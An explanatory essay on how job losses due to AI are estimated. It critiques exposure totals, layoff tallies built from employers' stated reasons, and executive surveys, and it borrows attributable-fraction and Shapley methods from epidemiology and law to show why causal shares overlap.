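In March 2023, economists at the bank Goldman Sachs estimated that generative AI could expose the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs to automation. This total adds up parts of jobs. Four people who each have a quarter of their work exposed count as one full-time job, and all four might stay employed. Piktochart's *How Many Jobs Will AI Replace by 2030?* (2026), a marketing page from a design-software company, gives the answer as "up to 300 million globally". Goldman did not say that any jobs would be lost by 2030 or any other date, so no later employment figure can show that its estimate was wrong.

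Goldman has since published a narrower estimate that allows for the difference between exposure and displacement. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the bank's economists Joseph Briggs and Sarah Dong calculated in August 2025 that wide adoption of AI could displace 6 to 7 percent of US workers, within a range of 3 to 14 percent. By June 2026 Briggs had raised the figure to about 9 percent, or 15 million people over ten years. He described them then as being "reallocated to new positions", but in his October note he called them displaced. Both descriptions can be true of someone who loses one job and finds another, but a reader who sees only "displaced" may picture 15 million unemployed people.

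The News International's *AI will cost 15m US jobs* (2026) presents a gross flow over ten years as a simple loss, and an expectation as a certainty. Briggs expects the timing of displacement to follow the business cycle, because companies have historically automated most during downturns. If he is right, displacement will be highest in recessions, when it is hardest to separate from the effects of the recession itself.

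Headlines can also make a scenario look like a forecast of job losses. The figure in Open Magazine's *AI Could Put 24 Million Jobs at Risk in Five Years* comes from a J.P. Morgan scenario in which AI affects 1.3 percent of the world's knowledge workers each year. The bank thought it more likely that people's tasks would change.

### Two in five jobs, or one in four

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, both publish global totals of jobs exposed to AI. The IMF's figure, from *Gen-AI* (Cazzaniga, Jaumotte and colleagues, 2024), is 40 percent of jobs worldwide, rising to about 60 percent in advanced economies. *Gen-AI* measures exposure by how far AI's abilities overlap with the human abilities a job requires. It also rates how likely AI is to complement the worker, given the nature of the job. An IMF presentation of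 the work divides the 60 percent into 27 percent with high complementarity and 33 percent with low, so AI may well help the workers in almost half of the exposed jobs in advanced economies.

Fore (2026), in *IMF chief warns AI's 'slow-moving tsunami' is coming*, reported the estimate to mean that 40 percent of jobs "will be augmented, downgraded, or eliminated". That figure combines people who gain with people who lose their jobs, so it cannot be a count of victims, and the word "will" turns a measure of overlap into a prediction. Two days later the Fund's managing director, Georgieva (2026), in *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong*, repeated the 40 percent figure and added that so far there was "no apparent impact on the job market".

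That statement describes the whole market, so there could still be losses in parts of it. Georgieva also cited IMF research showing that employers' demand had fallen by about 10 percent in highly exposed occupations in Asia and the Pacific. *Bridging Skill Gaps for the Future* (Jaumotte, 2026) links the spread of AI skills to lower employment in occupations with high exposure and low complementarity, which suggests that the 33 percent deserves more attention than the 60 percent. Comparisons of more and less exposed workers have mostly found no clear fall in employment, but *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (Meng and Chen, 2026) shows that those results are too imprecise to exclude a substantial fall.

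The ILO estimates that one job in four worldwide is exposed to generative AI. Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and jobs*, sorted exposed occupations into bands and placed only 3.3 percent of world employment in the highest. They found 34 percent of jobs exposed in high-income countries and 11 percent in low-income ones. The difference between the ILO's 25 percent and the IMF's 40 percent comes from how they define and measure exposure, and has nothing to do with how many people AI has harmed.

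### Exposure totals as planning tools

The best argument for exposure scores is that they are available before job losses show up in the statistics, and a government that waits for those losses will start retraining people too late. ILO's *One in four jobs at risk of being transformed by GenAI* presents the index as a tool for policymakers and says jobs are more likely to be transformed than replaced. Anthropic's researchers want a measure in place before large effects appear, so that they can recognise trouble early. For both purposes, the list of exposed occupations matters more than the total number of exposed jobs, because the list can help an education ministry choose which courses to revise or a statistical office decide whom to survey.

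It is less clear how well the scores predict trouble for workers. Anthropic compared its usage-based score with the US government's employment projections for 2024 to 2034 and found that projected growth was 0.6 percentage points lower for each additional 10 points of exposure. Massenkoff and McCrory call this relationship slight, and they found none for the 2023 ratings alone. Even a strong relationship would not have shown that exposed workers were losing jobs, because the projections are forecasts.

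The scores also go out of date. Eloundou and colleagues rated tasks against the models of early 2023, and economists were still using those ratings in 2026, when models could do far more on their own. Mouchel and colleagues recommend re-estimating an index as systems change and publishing its totals under different weights. They warn against using a score to make decisions about individual workers, and against treating a low score as a guarantee that a job is safe. News and research cover AI in offices much better than AI in kitchens or warehouses, so a low score may only mean that nobody has written about AI in that job.

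A July 2026 ILO report on South-East Asia is careful to distinguish jobs exposed to AI from jobs lost to it. RYT9's *ILO ชี้ AI กระทบแรงงานเกือบ 80 ล้านคนในเอเชียตอ.เฉียงใต้*, a Thai news story, reports that nearly 80 million workers, 22.9 percent of the total, are in occupations where AI could automate or assist with some of the work. Of these, 11.7 million are in the most exposed group, and the ILO found few signs that AI had led to large job cuts. The Thai headline includes both the 80 million and the absence of mass layoffs. Eco-Business' *Women, young workers to be hardest hit by AI disruption in Asean* reports a similar exposure of nearly one worker in four, but its headline includes only the threat.

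## Counting layoffs by the reason employers give

Unlike an exposure total, which includes people who may never lose anything, a stated-reason count adds up the jobs that employers say they are cutting because of AI. The best-known one in the United States comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago firm that companies hire to help dismissed staff find new work. Each month the firm totals the job cuts that US-based employers have announced and sorts them by reason. AI has been one of the reasons since 2023.

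Employers announced 75,321 job cuts in November 2026 (Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*, 2026). They cited AI for 20,992 of them, or 28 percent, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). From January to November they cited AI for 142,393 cuts, 21 percent of all announced cuts, and since 2023 they have cited it for about 214,000.

Far more Americans lose their jobs than these announcements include. Carter (2026), in *Job Market*, puts layoffs in October 2026 at 1.567 million, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 1.7 million layoffs and discharges in July. At roughly 1.6 million a month, the total would be nearly 18 million by the end of November, and the cuts citing AI equal about 0.8 percent of that. The percentage only gives a sense of scale, because Challenger counts planned cuts while the Bureau counts completed layoffs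 and discharges, including firings for misconduct.

National totals could neither confirm nor refute the tally's 142,393 cuts over eleven months, because the official monthly figure fell by more than 100,000 between July and October alone. This weakens a common reply to the tally, that labour data do not show AI replacing workers en masse. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour-market data firm Lightcast, said this in Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026). Her point is still a fair answer to anyone who claims mass replacement.

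### One reason for each cut

CME Group (2026), an exchange operator that publishes guides to economic releases, says Challenger's tally draws on mass-layoff data from state labour departments, where larger employers are legally required to file notices. Challenger evidently also uses companies' public statements, since its November report mentions a goal that Procter & Gamble had presented to investors. The firm records the reason an employer gives without verifying it.

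Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report December 2025* (2026) lists 28 reasons for the job cuts of 2025. The cuts listed under each reason add up to the year's total of 1,206,374, so each cut is counted under one reason even if the employer gave several. Some of the cuts listed under other reasons could easily have been partly due to AI.

| Reason in the 2025 tally | Announced cuts |
|---|---|
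| Market or economic conditions | 253,206 |
| Closing of a store, unit or department | 191,480 |
| Restructuring | 133,611 |
| Cost-cutting | 81,392 |
| Artificial intelligence | 54,836 |
| No reason provided | 21,918 |
| Technological update (possibly AI) | 20,219 |

The reasons employers give for layoffs can overlap. Cost-cutting is a motive, AI is a means, and a closing is an event. If a company buys a chatbot to save money and shuts a call centre, the lost jobs could be counted under any of the three, and two people sorting the same announcement might choose differently. In October 2025, employers cited cost-cutting most often, for 50,437 cuts, and AI second, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report October 2025* (2025). Some of the companies that cited cost-cutting may well have used AI to cut costs.

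Technology companies announced 154,445 job cuts in 2025. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, attributed them to both the industry's rapid move into AI and over-hiring during the previous decade. A tally that allows one reason per cut cannot record both. It also leaves open whether to count cuts attributed to technological updates that were "possibly AI" as AI cuts. Including them would raise the AI total for 2025 by 37 percent, to 75,055.

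The share of cuts that employers attribute to AI also depends on how many cuts they announce for other reasons. That share was 4.7 percent in the first eleven months of 2025, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2025), and more than four times that in the same months of 2026. The number of cuts attributed to AI rose only 2.6-fold, but the share grew faster because total announced cuts fell by 41 percent. The 2025 total included 293,753 cuts that the firm attributed to the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's drive to shrink the federal workforce.

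The firm's wording can obscure that these are employers' claims. In its December report, the firm wrote that AI "was cited for" 142 cuts that month and, in the next sentence, that AI "has been responsible for" 54,836 cuts over the year.

### A plan that runs to 2030

On 19 November 2026, Procter & Gamble, which makes household goods, told investors it would cut 20 to 30 percent of its product-supply jobs by 2030. Morningstar's *P&G to Cut Up to 30% of Product-Supply Workers Amid Automation Push* (2026) reports that the target includes contractors and is part of a long-running effort to lower supply-chain costs.

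P&G gave no headcount, so anyone adding this plan to a tally has to estimate one. The company had earlier told the stock exchange that 52,000 employees in 35 countries work in the affected areas, according to trend.at's *Procter & Gamble will bis 2030 durch Jobabbau 10 Mrd. sparen* (2026), an Austrian news story. Twenty to 30 percent of them would be 10,400 to 15,600 people, not counting contractors.

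Challenger appears to have entered a number of about that size. Its total for Ohio, where P&G has its headquarters, rose from 1,380 in November 2025 to 15,790 a year later, and consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts, their highest monthly total since at least 2012. The firm lists a cut by the location of the layoff or of the company's headquarters, whichever the announcement gives, so the Ohio total may well include jobs in dozens of countries. If Challenger entered between 10,400 and 15,600 cuts for P&G and attributed them to AI, P&G made up between half and three-quarters of the 20,992, and all other employers together cited AI for between 5,400 and 10,600 cuts.

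The tally counts the whole plan in November 2026, although P&G has four years to carry it out. Spread evenly, the cuts come to between 2,600 and 3,900 jobs a year worldwide. The plan may not require many dismissals. If 6 percent of these employees left voluntarily each year and P&G replaced none of them, the workforce would be about 22 percent smaller after four years. CME Group cautions that the series does not separate cuts planned soon from those planned for later, or layoffs from attrition (letting numbers fall as people leave). A company can also drop a plan when sales improve or a new chief executive arrives.

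It is also unclear how much of the plan is due to AI. Sellers (2026) concludes in *P&G's automation push puts up to 30% of supply jobs at risk* that automation and cost pressure both appear to be causes. P&G expects higher commodity prices to cost it about $1.4 billion after tax in its 2027 financial year. It named AI among its reasons, but automation in factories and warehouses also includes machinery that has little to do with AI. The investor presentation does not show how many of these jobs P&G would have kept without AI, which is the but-for question.

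One company can also appear in the tally more than once. In June 2025, P&G said it would cut up to 7,000 non-manufacturing jobs over two years. CME Group (2026) reports that announcements by P&G and the cosmetics company Estée Lauder led the 10,057 job cuts in consumer products in August 2026. The monthly totals do not show whether a later announcement adds new cuts or carries out an earlier plan.

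### From 1,265 to 20,992 in a month

Employers cited AI for 1,265 cuts in October 2026 and for more than sixteen times as many in November. The count varied as much in earlier months. The table combines Challenger's figures with those from Paoli (2025) for October 2025 and from Trading Economics' *November US Job Cuts Remain Elevated* for March 2026.

| Month | Cuts citing AI | Share of all announced cuts |
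|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 31,039 | 20% |
| November 2025 | 6,280 | 9% |
| December 2025 | 142 | 0.4% |
| March 2026 | 15,341 | 25% |
| May 2026 | 38,579 | 40% |
| October 2026 | 1,265 | 3% |
| November 2026 | 20,992 | 28% |

The monthly AI totals changed because the number of large companies publishing layoff plans changed, not because employers stopped using AI between October and December 2025 or took up sixteen times as much of it in November 2026. October accounted for 57 percent of the AI total for 2025, and March, May and November accounted for more than half of the 2026 total through November. A single announcement can also sharply raise other parts of the tally. In November 2025, telecommunications companies announced 15,139 cuts, mainly because of Verizon.

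Companies also choose when to announce layoffs. Andy Challenger has said that they used to announce them towards the end of the year, to match their financial years, but began to avoid the holidays after the practice became unpopular following the 2008 recession. His firm does not adjust its figures for the season.

24/7 Wall St.'s *P&G and Allstate tie job cuts to AI* (2026) reports that job-cut announcements rose by 71 percent in November while new claims for unemployment benefit fell to 181,000, the lowest number since 1969. Both can be true because someone whose job is due to go in 2029 has no reason to claim benefit in 2026, and most people who do claim never worked for a company that makes headlines. But a reader who took the 71 percent rise to mean that unemployment was rising would have been wrong.

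The number of separate employers citing AI each month would make a steadier series, since one company could move it by only one.

### AI washing and its opposite

Critics call it "AI washing" when a company blames AI for layoffs that have other causes. In CFO Brew's *‘AI-related’ layoffs may not be all they appear*, management scholar Peter Cappelli says that some of these announcements are spin and "the kind of thing investors want to hear". Executives who credit AI appear to be ahead of the competition, whereas blaming weak sales would mean admitting to a problem.

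It is less clear that the tactic works. In Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026), the business researcher Mark Ma describes a study of hundreds of AI investments and layoff announcements by US public companies over five years. Share prices rose after some of the AI layoffs, as at the payments company Block, but the average response was close to zero. The companies may still have gained by mentioning AI, since investors might have sold the shares if told that customers were leaving. A fair test would compare these layoffs with others of similar size for which the company gave a less flattering reason.

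Ma and his colleagues also found that announcements of AI investment and of job cuts attributed to AI rise together. Ma thinks this is unlikely to be a coincidence and takes it as a sign that companies treat cutting staff as part of their AI strategy. But AI washing could produce the same pattern, since a company that likes to talk about AI will do so both when it invests and when it cuts jobs.

Some of the companies Ma studied began dismissing staff before investing in AI, to free money for it. Another of CFO Brew's interviewees said that many current layoffs are of this kind, where a company cuts one product area to pay for another in which it plans to use more AI. AI is a but-for cause of these layoffs, because the company would have kept the staff had it not wanted to spend the money on AI. They are therefore not quite AI washing, but no software has taken over the work either. This matters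 when planning help for these workers, because their skills may still be in demand elsewhere.

Employers also have reasons to leave AI out of their explanations for layoffs. Ma's team analysed millions of employee reviews on Glassdoor and found the comments about AI much more negative than the reviews as a whole. A company that needs its remaining staff to work with new tools might prefer to call the cuts a restructuring. Nobody knows how often this happens, but if one in five of the restructuring cuts of 2025 was really due to AI, the AI total for that year should have been about 50% higher. Because the published figure has errors of unknown size in both directions, it can't be treated as a minimum or a maximum.

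### Layoffs that nobody announces

In October 2026, employers announced 43,994 cuts, less than 3 percent of the layoffs in the official figures for that month. CME Group notes that the tally leaves out jobs that companies eliminate in small batches over a longer time. It would also miss a dentist's receptionist who is let go after the office installs a booking program. If AI had played a part in just 1 percent of unannounced layoffs, that would have been about 15,000 people in October, twelve times the number of announced cuts for which employers cited AI.

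An industry can lose jobs with few announced layoffs, because companies that do not replace people who leave have no layoffs to announce. Sellers (2026), in *Payrolls stall in November as insurers cut jobs*, reports that US insurers shed jobs in November 2026 for the thirteenth month in a row. Their employment was therefore already falling in December 2025, when they announced only 118 cuts.

The tally would also omit the invented firm that had planned to hire 15 graduates and hired none. Challenger counts the hires that employers announce, which came to 678,188 between January and November 2026, about 72 percent of them seasonal, but not the people employers decided not to hire. Because US employers have lately been hiring and dismissing few people, much of any effect AI has had on employment may be on people who were never hired.

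### Asking executives

A survey can include companies that announce nothing, including those where AI has changed nothing. Ma cites an Atlanta Federal Reserve study in which about 90 percent of executives said that AI had not yet boosted productivity at their companies. That is not the share of companies where AI has eliminated no jobs, but it is indirect evidence about job losses. If software had taken over the work of dismissed staff and the company produced as much as before, output per worker would have risen, and the executive would probably have noticed. The finding is therefore evidence against large-scale replacement of workers in most of these companies.

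It does not rule out replacement. An executive may measure productivity as output relative to total spending, including software, and a few dozen lost jobs are barely noticeable in a company of thousands. Executives may also cut jobs in expectation of gains that have not arrived. Ma argues that managers who have spent heavily on AI are under pressure to show a return, and that cutting staff is a quick way to do so. A survey about the past and a tally of planned job cuts could therefore both be accurate if most companies have seen no gain so far and some of them are dismissing people anyway.

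If 90 percent of executives report no effect, their companies don't necessarily employ 90 percent of workers. Suppose a survey covers 90 companies with 50 employees each and 10 companies with 5,000 each. If only the executives of the ten large companies report an effect, 90 percent of the answers are "none", but the other 10 percent come from companies that employ more than nine-tenths of the workers. To estimate the number of people affected, researchers have to ask how large the effect was and weight each answer by the size of the company.

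The wording of the question matters as much. "Has AI changed the number of people you employ?" asks for a net figure, so an executive who hired as many people as were dismissed could truthfully say no. "How many people would you employ today if you had not adopted AI?" requires the executive to guess what would have happened without AI. The gap between the net change and the number of people dismissed is likely to grow. CFO Brew reports that finance chiefs in a National Bureau of Economic Research study expect their workforces to move from routine clerical work towards skilled technical roles. A company could make that change with the same headcount and still put many clerks out of work.

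### Which industries cite AI

The tally shows who blames AI more reliably than it shows how many jobs AI has ended. For most of 2026, the blame came mostly from technology companies. Andy Challenger said that in November, consumer product makers and insurers were the ones tying AI to long-term plans for how they work. Insurers announced 5,711 cuts that month, the most Challenger has recorded for the industry and slightly more than the 5,459 in November 2008, during the financial crisis. Technology companies announced 6,949, 44 percent fewer than a year before, though they still lead for the year with 178,450.

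These industry totals include cuts made for any reason, so they do not show how many insurance job cuts employers attributed to AI. The evidence that blaming AI for job cuts has spread beyond technology companies comes mainly from two companies, P&G and the insurer Allstate, which cited AI as a factor in its reductions. Other employers may follow them, or the number of cuts attributed to AI may fall back to about a thousand, as it did after earlier peaks. Ryan Nunn of the Yale Budget Lab, a research centre, told CFO Brew that hiring in finance and insurance had slowed slightly as companies there adopted AI, but had also slowed across the labour market.

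Because the announcements name companies, researchers can follow them up. P&G reported about 104,000 employees at the end of June 2026, 49 percent of them in manufacturing, and its later annual reports should show whether that workforce shrinks as planned. Following up every employer that has cited AI since 2023 would show how many of the 214,000 announced cuts took place and whether the companies later hired other people for the same work.

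## Attributable fractions and causes that act together

An employer's stated reason covers a whole layoff announcement, and it is seldom possible to tell whether AI ended a particular job. Epidemiologists have the same difficulty with cancer, because most tumours carry no mark of what caused them. So they compare how often a disease occurs in groups of people who were and were not exposed to a suspected cause, and estimate the share of cases that would not have occurred without it. They call this share an attributable fraction.

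### From a risk ratio to a share of cases

A risk is the proportion of a group that comes to harm over a stated period. The risk ratio, or RR, is the risk among people in contact with the cause divided by the risk among everyone else. (Epidemiologists call people in contact with a cause "exposed", which is a different thing from holding an exposed job.) Suppose 3 percent of workers whose employers use AI for their kind of work lose their jobs in a year, against 2 percent of other workers. The ratio is 1.5. If AI accounts for the whole difference, then of every three people who lost an affected job, two would have lost it anyway. In general, for every RR cases among people in contact with the cause, 1 would have occurred without it and RR − 1 would not. The attributable fraction among these people is therefore

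(RR − 1) / RR

which here is 0.5/1.5, or one third.

That is the share for people in affected jobs. To find the share of all job losses, a researcher also needs to know how many people hold such jobs. Levin published a formula for this in 1953, and *An illustration of and programs estimating attributable fractions in large scale surveys* describes his idea as separating the cases one would expect anyway from the excess. Let p be the proportion of the population in contact with the cause, and let the risk among everyone else be 1. The average risk is then (1 − p) + p × RR, which equals 1 + p(RR − 1). Without the cause it would be 1. The difference, as a share of the average risk, is

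p(RR − 1) / (1 + p(RR − 1)).

If 30 percent of workers are in affected jobs and the risk ratio is 1.5, the population attributable fraction is 0.15/1.15, or 13 percent. Counting people in a hypothetical workforce of one million gives the same result.

| | Workers | Lost their jobs | Expected at 2 percent | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affected jobs | 300,000 | 9,000 | 6,000 | 3,000 |
| Other jobs | 700,000 | 14,000 | 14,000 | 0 |
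| All | 1,000,000 | 23,000 | 20,000 | 3,000 |

The 3,000 excess losses are 13 percent of the 23,000. Nobody knows which 3,000 of the 9,000 they are.

Now suppose that many of the affected jobs are in banks, where high interest rates alone would have raised the risk of job loss. Without AI, 2.5 percent of the people in affected jobs would have lost them, so the true ratio is 1.2, and confounding inflated it to 1.5. Levin's formula with a ratio of 1.2 gives 0.06/1.06, or just under 6 percent.

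Even that figure is slightly wrong. At 2.5 percent, 7,500 people in affected jobs would have lost them without AI, which leaves 1,500 excess losses, or 6.5 percent of the 23,000. Levin's formula assumes that people in affected jobs would otherwise have had the same risk as everybody else, which is not true here. *Attributing the burden of cancer at work* points out that the formula is guaranteed to be valid only without confounding, while cancer studies usually adjust their ratios for at least age and sex. Ferguson, Alvarez and colleagues (2024) deal with this error at length in *Bias assessment and correction for Levin’s population attributable fraction*. A formula by the epidemiologist Olli Miettinen avoids it by multiplying (RR − 1)/RR by the share of all cases who were in contact with the cause. In the invented workforce, that is 0.2/1.2 times 9,000/23,000, which gives the correct 6.5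 percent.

The choice of formula matters much less here than the ratio. Moving it from 1.5 to 1.2 halves the number of people harmed.

### What the fraction takes for granted

Levine lists three textbook conditions for reading an attributable fraction as the share of harm that would disappear without the cause. The estimate must be unbiased, the risk factor must cause the harm and not merely accompany it, and removing it must leave the other risk factors unchanged. The third condition is hard to satisfy for job losses, because a bank that gave up AI might move the work to a cheaper country and dismiss the same people.

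The attributable fraction also depends on how widely the researcher defines contact with the cause. Levine's extreme example is to treat being over 15 as a risk factor for breast cancer, which would give a fraction of about 100 percent and explain nothing. Widening a more reasonable definition can also raise the fraction, though by less. Suppose that, in the workforce of one million, 200,000 of the people in "other" jobs use AI occasionally and have a 2.2 percent risk of losing their jobs, while the remaining 500,000 have a 2 percent risk. If only the original 300,000 count as affected, the fraction is 12 percent. Including the occasional users raises it to 14.5 percent but lowers the affected group's risk of job loss from 3 percent to 2.7. A campaigner could therefore use the same records to report a larger share by widening the definition or a higher risk by narrowing it.

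### Why the shares add up to more than 100 percent

*Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) compares the components of a sufficient cause to the switch, working bulb, sound wiring and power that a light needs to come on. Blocking any one component would have prevented the case. So a case that needed both smoking and asbestos is fully attributable to each, and adding their attributable fractions counts it twice.

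The standard illustration is a 1979 study by Hammond, Selikoff and Seidman, which compared American insulation workers with men who were not exposed to asbestos dust at work. *Age Standardized Lung Cancer Death Rates*, a teaching page from Virginia Commonwealth University, reproduces their results as lung cancer deaths per 100,000 man-years, meaning for every 100,000 men followed for one year.

| | Non-smokers | Smokers |
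|---|---|---|
| No work with asbestos | 11 | 123 |
| Asbestos workers | 58 | 602 |

The men who both smoked and worked with asbestos had a death rate of 602. Without asbestos, their rate would have been 123, so asbestos accounts for 479 of the 602 deaths, or 80 percent. Without smoking, it would have been 58, so smoking accounts for 544, or 90 percent, and the two shares add up to 170 percent.

Splitting the 602 deaths into parts shows where the extra 70 comes from. About 11 would have happened with neither cause. Asbestos alone adds 47 and smoking alone adds 112. The remaining 432, or 72 percent of the total, occurred only because the men were exposed to both, and each fraction includes all of them. VCU asks its students which of the two is associated with more lung cancer. Smoking has the larger fraction, but removing either one would have prevented the same 432 deaths.

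The amount of overlap between the fractions varies from study to study, and Hammond's is at the high end. *Additive Synergism between Asbestos and Smoking in Lung Cancer Risk* (2015) pooled 17 studies and found a much weaker joint effect. In the cohort studies, which follow groups of people over time, asbestos alone multiplied the risk by 2.72, smoking alone by 6.42 and both together by 8.90. By the same arithmetic, asbestos accounts for 28 percent of the cases among men exposed to both, and smoking for 69 percent. These shares total only 97 percent but still overlap slightly, because 89 percent of the cases needed at least one of the two causes. A total above 100 percent therefore proves overlap, but shares can overlap without reaching it. *Absence of multiplicative interactions between occupational lung carcinogens and tobacco smoking* (2017) reports that among Quebec asbestos miners and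 millers, the two causes together did not add more risk than the sum of what each added separately.

Misunderstanding this led critics of a 1970s paper into a bad argument. The paper, by scientists at the US National Institutes of Health, proposed that as much as 40 percent of cancer was attributable to hazards at work. The critics replied that smoking, diet and alcohol accounted for so much cancer that far less than 40 percent was left. Rothman and Greenland call this reply fallacious because it assumes that every case has one cause. They do not say that 40 percent was right, and many scientists thought it too high, but the critics needed evidence about occupational cancer to show that. In the same way, an economist who showed that interest rates accounted for 70 percent of an industry's job losses would not have shown that AI accounted for at most 30 percent.

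The sum of such fractions has no upper limit, and some categories of cause are so broad that their fraction must be 100 percent. A widely publicized claim in 1960 was that as much as 90 percent of cancer is environmental. Rothman and Greenland reply that if "environment" means everything that is not genetic, every sufficient cause includes some of it, so the correct figure is 100 percent. By the same reasoning, every disease is also 100 percent genetic. They illustrate this with a breed of fowl that gets yellow shanks when it eats yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several breeds concludes that the trait is hereditary, because only one breed develops it. Another farmer, who keeps only that breed and varies the feed, concludes that the trait comes from diet, and both are right about their own flocks.

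Economists studying AI can easily end up in either farmer's position. If all the firms they study have lost customers, AI looks like the cause of job cuts, because the firms that use it cut more. If all the firms use AI, demand looks like the cause, because the firms that have lost customers cut more. Rothman and Greenland argue more generally that the strength of a cause depends on the prevalence of the causes it acts with. AI eliminated 50 of the 100 jobs at the invented firm because demand had also fallen, but would have eliminated 30 in a year of steady demand. A risk ratio measured in a recession therefore may not hold in a boom, even if the software and the way managers use it stay the same.

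### Dividing the hundred posts

At the invented firm, the but-for counts of 50 for AI and 70 for demand overlap in the same way. Both include the 30 posts that ended only because both causes were present, and neither includes the 10 that either cause alone would have ended.

To make the parts add up to 100, one can remove the causes one after the other and credit each with the posts its removal saves, but the result depends on the order. Removing AI first saves 50 posts, and removing weak demand then saves the other 50. Removing weak demand first saves 70, which leaves 30 for AI. The usual remedy is to average each cause's share over all the orders.

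| Order | Posts saved by removing AI | Posts saved by removing weak demand |
|---|---|---|
| AI first | 50 | 50 |
| Weak demand first | 30 | 70 |
| Average | 40 | 60 |

Economists call this average the Shapley value, after Lloyd Shapley, who devised it to divide gains among people who cooperate. In epidemiology, Eide and Gefeller proposed the same calculation as the average attributable fraction, which *Approaches to quantify the contribution of multiple anemia risk factors* explains and applies to anaemia. The number of possible orders grows from two with two causes to more than 3.5 million with ten, so researchers usually draw a random sample of orders. *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions* (2020) suggests drawing at least 1,000.

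The 40 posts attributed to AI consist of the 20 it ended alone, half of the 30 that needed both causes, and half of the 10 that either cause would have ended. The halves come from giving equal weight to each order in which the causes could be removed, and no evidence from the firm supports them. The figure doesn't describe any particular 40 people, and no decision would have saved 40 posts, since keeping AI out would have saved 50 with the slump and 30 without it.

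AI's share also depends on how the analyst lists the causes. Suppose demand fell only because borrowing became more expensive and a large customer left, and neither event would have been enough alone. An analyst who lists AI and these two events as three causes, instead of AI and the slump as two, will attribute a third of the 30 shared posts to AI instead of half. AI's share of the 10 posts rises from a half to two thirds, because removing either of the other two events undoes the slump. AI's total falls from 40 posts to about 37, although nothing at the firm has changed. A lobbyist could shrink AI's share further by dividing "the economy" into more parts.

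Levine quotes the statistician Oscar Kempthorne's view that dividing causation into quantities is meaningless when several factors together determine the outcome. That seems right about causes. But people sometimes have to divide a bill, and then it helps to have a rule that treats the parties symmetrically and allocates exactly the whole amount, as Shapley's method does. *Individual causal attribution in occupational disease claims* (2026) includes this method among the ways of dividing responsibility for a worker's illness between the job and everything else. If AI suppliers and the state were to share the cost of retraining the 100 people, a 40 to 60 split would be a defensible starting point, but only as a rule for sharing costs. *Structural limits of single-barrier reform in algorithmic recourse* (2026), which uses Shapley's method to divide responsibility among 11 barriers, describes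 its result as an allocation under the model and "not as a causal claim".

Greenland and Robins (1988), in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, also leave the division to the law. Where a cancer needed both asbestos and smoking, each is fully a cause, and science cannot settle who should pay. They observed that American courts at the time usually made the party responsible for the asbestos pay full compensation to victims who smoked. A court that followed this practice with AI and a recession would hold AI responsible for all 30 shared posts, and this would not be an arithmetic error.

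### Harms that AI only brings forward

An attributable fraction includes only the excess cases, which make up the but-for count. It leaves out the other etiologic cases, in which the cause brought forward a harm that would have happened later in the period anyway. Researchers can usually learn only the number of excess cases from health data. Greenland and Robins show why with an invented group of soldiers present at a nuclear weapons test.

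Twenty-four of the soldiers develop leukaemia within 20 years, none of them in the first five years and six in the last five. A perfect comparison group shows that 18 would have developed it without the radiation. Radiation may have caused six new cases and played no part in the other 18, in which case it harmed a quarter of the patients. Or it may have brought the disease forward by five years in everyone who was going to get it. Without radiation, the last six patients would then have fallen ill after the study ended and the other 18 later within it, so radiation harmed all 24. Both explanations fit the 24 observed cases and the 18 expected. Choosing between them requires knowledge of how radiation acts on the body, and studying a million soldiers instead of a few thousand would not help.

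Job losses can be read in the same two ways. If 24 clerks lose their jobs at firms with AI and 18 would have lost them anyway, AI may have harmed six people, or it may have cost all 24 some months of pay by ending their jobs sooner. Records of when managers had planned to close the posts would help show which happened, but most firms do not record whom they would have dismissed two years later.

The result of (RR − 1)/RR also depends on whether RR compares risks or rates. A risk is a proportion of a fixed group over a period, whereas a rate is the number of losses per month among people who still have something to lose. The monthly layoff figures of the Bureau of Labor Statistics are rates. Suppose clerks keep their jobs for ten years on average and leave at a constant rate, and AI halves the time that each of them stays. AI has then harmed every clerk. The rate of job loss has doubled, so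 the formula gives 50 percent. After ten years, 86 percent of the clerks have lost their jobs, against 63 percent without AI, so the excess is 27 percent of the losses. Greenland and Robins work through this case with deaths in place of job losses, and all three answers (100, 50 and 27 percent) are correct. They say the formula is valid for excess cases when the ratio compares proportions in a fixed group. Rates and risks give nearly the same result while only a few people have lost their jobs, but they diverge over the ten years in this example.

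Over a long enough period, excess job losses can fall to zero, as excess deaths do. A claim that AI has caused no lasting job losses over a decade could be true merely because the jobs it ended would have disappeared within the decade anyway.

Measuring the time lost avoids this and does not require choosing between the two stories about the soldiers. The average time lost across the whole group depends only on how many people would still have been healthy at each date, which a good comparison group can show. For the clerks it is five years each. Greenland and Robins do not consider this measure always the best. A dormitory for homeless people prevents deaths from freezing, and a society may care about preventing those deaths however few years this adds, even if some of the people saved soon die of alcoholism. Similarly, someone who loses a job a year before it would have ended anyway may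 have lost the year needed to complete a pension.

### When courts require the risk to double

American courts have used the attributable fraction to decide individual claims. A plaintiff has to show that the accused cause more likely than not produced the injury. A relative risk (RR) of 2 makes the attributable fraction, (RR − 1)/RR, one half, so several courts have reasoned that evidence of relative risk can be enough to prove causation only if the ratio is above 2. Schachtman Law's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks*, a defence lawyer's collection of such cases, quotes a 1982 ruling about swine flu vaccine and Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder. The court found that where vaccination more than doubled the risk, it had more likely than not caused a given patient's illness.

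The best-known statement of the rule is in Kozinski (1995), the opinion in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc*. Two children with malformed limbs had sued the maker of Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness that about 17.5 million pregnant women in the United States had taken. Such defects occur in about one birth in a thousand, so Judge Kozinski required evidence that they occurred in more than two births in a thousand among mothers who took the drug. The children's experts had no such evidence, and the children lost. They would probably have lost under a less strict rule too, since every published study had found that the drug did not cause birth defects.

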